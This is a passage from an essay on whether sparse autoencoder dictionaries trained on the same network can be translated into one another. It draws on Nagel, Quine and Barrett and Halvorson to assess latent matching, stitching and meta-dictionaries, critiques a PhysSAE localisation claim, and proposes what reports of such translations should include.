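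Barrett and Halvorson repair the standard by requiring translations in both directions. Each translation must turn consequences of one theory into consequences of the other, and translating a statement there and back must produce a statement equivalent to it in the original theory. They prove that definitionally equivalent theories always pass this test, and that theories that pass it are definitionally equivalent if they have no terms in common. Quine's idea, with this repair, is therefore nearly the same as Glymour's.

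The condition about shared terms is important because two theories can be translated into each other and still disagree. Suppose that in one theory exactly one thing exists and it is round, and in another exactly one thing exists and it is not round. If we translate "round" as "not round" in both directions, translating any sentence there and back gives an equivalent sentence. But if "round" means the same in both theories, they contradict each other. A successful translation shows that two theories have the same logical structure. To tell whether they agree, we also need to know what their terms stand for. Quine's separate thesis of the indeterminacy of translation implies that the evidence may not settle what the terms stand for.

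### Six tests for a translation

The accounts differ on what a reduction is for, but together they suggest six questions to ask about any proposed translation between two descriptions:

1. Are the links stated in advance? Nagel's demand for explicit statements is hard to meet if the links can change whenever a derivation fails.
2. Do the links cover all the terms? If some terms have no counterpart, the reduction is partial, and only the laws that follow from the existing links carry over.
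3. Are the links more than curve-fitting? They should hold in cases that nobody used to choose them, as the temperature law does for two gases separated by a piston. A list that grows with every new case fails this test.
4. Do the links carry explanations and predictions as well as vocabulary? The laws of one description should follow from the other, together with an account of why they work where they do.
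5. Is the error bounded? "Close enough" needs a number and a range of conditions, such as 0.5% at up to a tenth of the speed of light.
6. Does the translation run both ways? If every statement survives the round trip, the descriptions have the same structure. If the translation works in only one direction, the most it can establish is a reduction.

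## What translation settles and what it leaves in dispute

The six tests apply to theories, which have laws as well as terms. A dictionary has only terms, but predictions about when each latent is active and what ablating it changes can stand in for laws. A good translation should therefore carry over codes and effects as well as directions.

### A verdict on each method

Three of the four methods link the latents of one dictionary to those of another:

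| Test | Matching | Stitching | Meta-dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links stated in advance | Yes, with a preset threshold | No, the threshold came from the results | No, training finds the links |
| All terms covered | No | No, novel latents lack a counterpart | Yes, but roughly |
| Links hold in new cases | Mostly, for close matches | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Predictions carry over | Codes and effects, for close matches | Reconstruction only | Effects, in a few cases |
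| Error bounded | Yes, by the output test | On average | On average, and large |
| Works in both directions | Mostly | Not for novel latents | No |

If two latents have nearly the same direction, codes and ablation effect, replacing one with the other changes little more than the label. Such close matches cover only part of each dictionary, from 12% to 70% of the pairs in Li's three vision settings.

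Even a good match can be asymmetric, with one latent accounting for nearly all of the other but not vice versa. A single cosine for the pair would hide this. Suvorikova and colleagues give an example from a small language model trained on simple stories, in which two latents from different seeds both respond most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the optimal-transport plan sends 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight.

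Stitching shows that a wider dictionary adds latents that a narrower one lacks, such as the "make sure" latent in GPT-2. The wider dictionary also revises some of the old latents, because absorption can narrow a latent for dogs to dogs other than labradors. The matches between latents are less secure than they would be under a preset rule, because Leask and colleagues set their cosine thresholds after seeing the results. They advise trying SAEs of several widths and using the one that suits the task.

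A meta-dictionary provides bridge laws that run one way, from simple parts to combined directions. These laws are incomplete, since the GPT-2 meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. They also give no rule for when a latent is active, so we can know that the "Einstein" direction contains parts for science and Germany without knowing which texts activate the latent. The 55% comes from the directions that the meta-SAE trained on, whereas the bridge law for temperature has support from cases not used to find it.

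An ensemble combines dictionaries without linking their latents, so it has no links to test and does not reduce one dictionary to another. It resembles the conjunction of two theories. Someone who accepts both thermodynamics and the kinetic theory still needs a bridge law to connect temperature with molecular energy.

### Why the remaining disagreement may not matter

With all of these methods, some disagreement remains even after the best available translation. There is a good case that most of it is harmless. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, stable latents carry most of the signal, while the unstable ones have little individual effect and lie in a region that seeds share. Two dictionaries could then contain much the same information and differ mainly in how they divide up its less important parts. Philosophers who defend Nagel's model accept partial reductions, so a translation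 doesn't have to cover every latent to be useful.

This argument is strongest for latents that respond to word fragments, whose loss would matter little. It is weaker for unmatched latents that seem to capture real patterns, such as the zinc-binding latents in Boltz-1. A shared subspace also shows only limited agreement, since Li could rarely rebuild an unmatched latent's effect from another SAE's codes.

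### Conclusions that do not need matched latents

Some conclusions might hold in every dictionary even if the latents behind them differ. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) argue for this in *PhysSAE*, using physics-informed neural networks. Such a network learns to solve a differential equation, and its training penalises outputs that violate it. For example, the network might take a position and a time and return the temperature at that point.

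Patil and colleagues trained three networks for each of six problems, including heat flow, shock waves and a moving quantum wave, and three SAEs of width 512 for each network, changing only the seed. By the usual standard, SAEs of the same network had almost nothing in common. After matching with the Hungarian algorithm, their mean decoder cosine was 0.353, and only 1.5% of the latents had a match above 0.7.

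For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution, they then chose the latent whose code correlated with it most strongly, ablated that latent, and recorded how the output changed at every position and time. They measured causal localisation as the smallest share of these points that contains 80% of the total change. This share averaged 0.32 for SAE latents and 0.59 for principal components, so the SAE latents had more concentrated effects.

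Patil and colleagues report that localisation was stable across network seeds, with a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six problems. They conclude that localisation is a property of the network's representation and does not depend on a particular SAE.

The experiment does not directly test that conclusion, because the ablations used only the first of the three SAEs for each network. They cannot show whether SAEs that disagree about latents agree about localisation. The spreads printed beside the averages range from 0.11 to 0.33, much larger than 0.05. They may include differences between physical quantities as well as between networks, but if so, they cannot confirm the 0.05 figure.

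There is also a mathematical reason to expect similar localisation from unrelated latents. The SAEs decompose the last hidden layer, and the output is a linear function of that layer. If a latent has code $f(x,t)$ at position $x$ and time $t$ and decoder direction $d$, and $W$ contains the output weights, ablating the latent changes the output by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = f(x,t)\,(W d)$$

The factor $Wd$ is the same at every point, so the decoder direction affects the size of the change but not how it is spread over the domain. That spread depends only on where the latent is active. Because the L1 penalty pushes codes towards zero, SAEs trained with the same penalty could have similarly concentrated effects even if their latents captured different things.

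A comparison with control latents could have addressed this concern. For each chosen latent, Patil and colleagues ablated ten others with similar average activity. But they interpret the sign of the difference between chosen and control latents in two opposite ways. By their written definition, the chosen latents were less localised than the controls in four of the six problems, which would mean localisation has little to do with the physical quantities.

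The correlations are better evidence for a conclusion that doesn't need matched latents. The strongest correlation between a latent and a physical quantity averaged between 0.68 and 0.94, depending on the problem, with a standard deviation of at most 0.052 across networks. These values far exceed those from randomly shuffled data, but shuffling is a lenient test here because it destroys the smoothness that the codes and the physical quantities share.

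The result supports claims such as "some latent tracks the moving wave", which can be true of two dictionaries even if the latents have low cosine similarity. Researchers can establish such a claim without matching latents by repeating the whole analysis with each SAE and comparing the conclusions. A claim about a particular latent, such as its full list of effects, requires matching that latent to one in the other dictionary.

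### How a good score can hide a conflict

Conversely, translation scores can look good because they leave out the difficult latents. A threshold removes poor matches, and an average lets many easy matches outweigh a few bad ones. Weighting by activity has a similar effect. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs across seeds on GPT-2, Pythia 160M and a larger story model, at two widths each. They ranked the latents by energy (average squared code) and measured how much each part of the ranking contributed to the mismatch between codes. The strongest latents, with half of the energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the mismatch, while the weakest, with a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%.

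A high explained variance is little evidence about these weak latents, because they contribute little to the reconstruction. Giving them little weight is reasonable if the aim is to summarise a network's usual behaviour, but a researcher looking for a rare behaviour may care most about them.

The choice of similarity measure can also decide whether two latents match. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that latents with nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, and consider two latents with the directions

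$$d = \frac{u + 0.2\,v}{\sqrt{1.04}}, \qquad d' = \frac{u - 0.2\,v}{\sqrt{1.04}}$$

The two latents have a decoder cosine of 0.92, well above the usual threshold. But if the later layers ignore $u$ and respond linearly to $v$, ablating one latent moves the output in exactly the opposite direction from ablating the other. If their codes are identical, the pair has a layer error of 0.15, which passes Li's layer rule, and an output error of 4, compared with 1 for an ablation that does nothing. A cosine alone cannot rule out such extreme cases, though they are probably rare, since the layer rule seldom passed a pair that failed the output test.

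Comparisons of whole networks face the same problem. *From Plato to Aristotle* treats each comparison as a criterion that a pair of networks passes or fails. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair that passes it also passes the other. Sometimes neither criterion is stronger. For example, two networks can have the same nearest neighbours for each input but different shortest sets of links connecting all the inputs, or the reverse. The paper argues that differences in criteria explain why four studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether AI models are becoming more alike.

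For dictionaries, calling two latents "the same" likewise requires a stated test. In Li's experiments, the output test was in practice stricter than requiring two cosines above 0.7. A pair of latents that passes only the cosine test is a candidate translation whose effects still need checking.

### Two objects and two pairings

A picture of a blue square and a red circle shows how two dictionaries with identical directions can still give conflicting descriptions. If the activation is the sum of the four perpendicular colour and shape directions, a picture of a blue circle and a red square produces the same activation:

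$$(d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}) + (d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{circle}}) = (d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{circle}}) + (d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{square}})$$

The six-latent dictionary describes both pictures with a code of 1 for each of the four features, so the codes don't show which colour belongs to which shape. The nine-latent dictionary can describe them exactly with codes of $\sqrt2$ for "blue square" and "red circle", with the same codes for "blue circle" and "red square", or with all four combinations at half strength. The L1 penalty is $2\sqrt2$ in every case, so it doesn't favour any of these descriptions. But if the SAE allows only two active latents, an exact reconstruction must use one of the two pairings.

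The simple encoder that works for single objects cannot select one of the correct pairings, because all four combinations get the same response. With ReLU, all four latents fire at full strength, and the reconstruction is twice the activation. With TopK and $k = 2$, tiny differences between the weights break the tie and could select "blue square" and "blue circle", which would count blue twice and leave out red. Training on pictures with two objects might lead the encoder to use one of the correct pairings, but which one could depend on the seed. If two SAEs used different pairings, every latent would still have a decoder cosine of 1 with its match in the other SAE, but no matched pair would fire together on these pictures.

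This is a disagreement about the network only if the activation contains more than the sum. If it contains only the sum, later layers that read it cannot distinguish the two pictures either. One pairing is correct for the picture, but the activation contains no information about which one. The two SAEs then differ only in their descriptions, and the six-latent dictionary describes the network more accurately because it adds no pairing.

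The network might instead record the pairing, for example in an extra direction that is present only when a square is blue. The two pictures would then produce different activations, and an SAE with the wrong pairing would misdescribe the network. Researchers can test for this without an SAE by showing the network both pictures and comparing the activations.

Ablating "blue square" also seems like a way to settle the question. In an SAE that pairs blue with square, the ablation subtracts blue and square and leaves red and circle. In an SAE that uses the other pairing, "blue square" has a code of 0, so ablating it changes nothing. The output error on this picture is 1, so the output test detects a conflict that decoder cosines miss.

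However, the test cannot show which SAE is right. Suppose a later layer has a neuron for each combination of colour and shape, and the "blue square" neuron, for example, outputs $\max(0, \text{blue} + \text{square} - 1)$. Before the ablation, all four neurons output 1. Afterwards, only the "red circle" neuron does. The edit seems to have removed one object and left the other intact, but subtracting blue and circle works equally well and leaves only "red square" active. The ablation has therefore created a pairing that the activation did not contain.

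Ablating the rival combination as well can prevent this mistake. If both edits leave an equally clean object, the first result is no evidence that the network had paired the features. Both SAEs can also be consistent with the same result when someone subtracts a given vector from the activation, but they use different vectors to represent an object in the picture.

### Could there be no right translation?

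W. V. Quine argued that translating between languages can involve a choice with no correct answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* illustrates his argument with a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "gavagai". The translator guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl.

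A second translator guesses that "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part". This guess fits the same observations, because a rabbit is never present without its parts. The two translations refer to different things, but nothing in the speaker's behaviour favours one over the other.

Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of the two translations is correct, which is a stronger claim than that we cannot find out what the speaker means. He held that physical facts must settle any real question, as facts about molecular motion settle the temperature of a gas. For meaning, the relevant physical facts are those about observable behaviour, and these fit both translations.

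Nimtz (2005) points out in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* that this conclusion about reference needs two premises. The first is that the use of a language is compatible with many assignments of words to things. Quine supported it with proxy functions, which replace every object with a stand-in and adjust the predicates so that the same sentences stay true. The second is that use alone determines what words refer to. Someone who rejects the second premise can accept the first and still believe that "gavagai" has a definite reference.

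Paulo and Belrose's matching results can look like a case of this indeterminacy. Their encoder and decoder matchings gave some latents different partners, much as two translation manuals can give different translations of the same word.

In most of these cases, the resemblance is superficial. Quine's two translations both fit the evidence perfectly, but Paulo and Belrose found that when the two matchings gave a latent different partners, the cosines were usually low in both. Two poor matches suggest that the other dictionary has no counterpart for the latent. Researchers can also compare codes and ablation effects for more evidence. If two candidates still did equally well on every measure, they would be near-duplicates, and choosing between them would hardly matter.

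The two pairings in the two-object picture are a closer parallel, since both reconstruct the activation perfectly and have the same penalty. The meta-dictionary for the coloured shapes is another. A shift in every colour direction can cancel an opposite shift in every shape direction, much as the changes cancel with a proxy function, so we can't tell from the coloured shapes whether a meta-latent stands for "blue" or for "blue plus the average shape".

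But concluding from these ties that there is no right answer requires assuming that reconstruction alone determines what the features are. That assumption is the counterpart of Nimtz's second premise, and there is good reason to reject it. Many researchers care about the features that a network uses, and they can observe much more than reconstructions. Showing the network a patch of blue with no shape could distinguish "blue" from "blue plus the average shape", and comparing its activations for the two pictures could show whether it records a pairing. If every such test ended in a tie, the remaining choice would only be one of description.

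Seed dependence alone doesn't establish such a tie. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the SAE loss having many local optima, which are solutions that small changes cannot improve. They suggest viewing feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide up activation space. But local optima need not be equally good, so SAEs trained from two seeds may differ just because one of them missed a feature.

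### What a report of a translation should include

Readers can judge a translation only if they know what it covers and where it fails. A report should give four things:

1. **Coverage.** State how many latents have a counterpart at a threshold chosen in advance, and how much of the total energy they carry. The two figures can differ greatly.
2. **Direction.** Give results from A to B and from B to A, and check what survives a round trip. A one-to-one pairing looks symmetrical even when one latent accounts for only half of the other.
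3. **Error on interventions.** Report how many pairs pass an ablation test beside the number with high cosines. Measure this on inputs that played no part in choosing the matches or thresholds.
4. **What is left over.** Describe the unmatched latents, including what they respond to, how much ablating them changes the output, and whether they lie in a subspace that other seeds share.

The report should also name the inputs, because the result can depend on them. Suvorikova and colleagues found that the mismatch between five SAEs of a small story model was 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. The difference was clear when they weighted latents by energy but not when they weighted them equally. In three larger models with ten seeds each, they found no clear difference between the topics.

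Li's results already include much of this information for his vision models, but they lack a description of the leftover latents because he could name very few of the latents he sampled.
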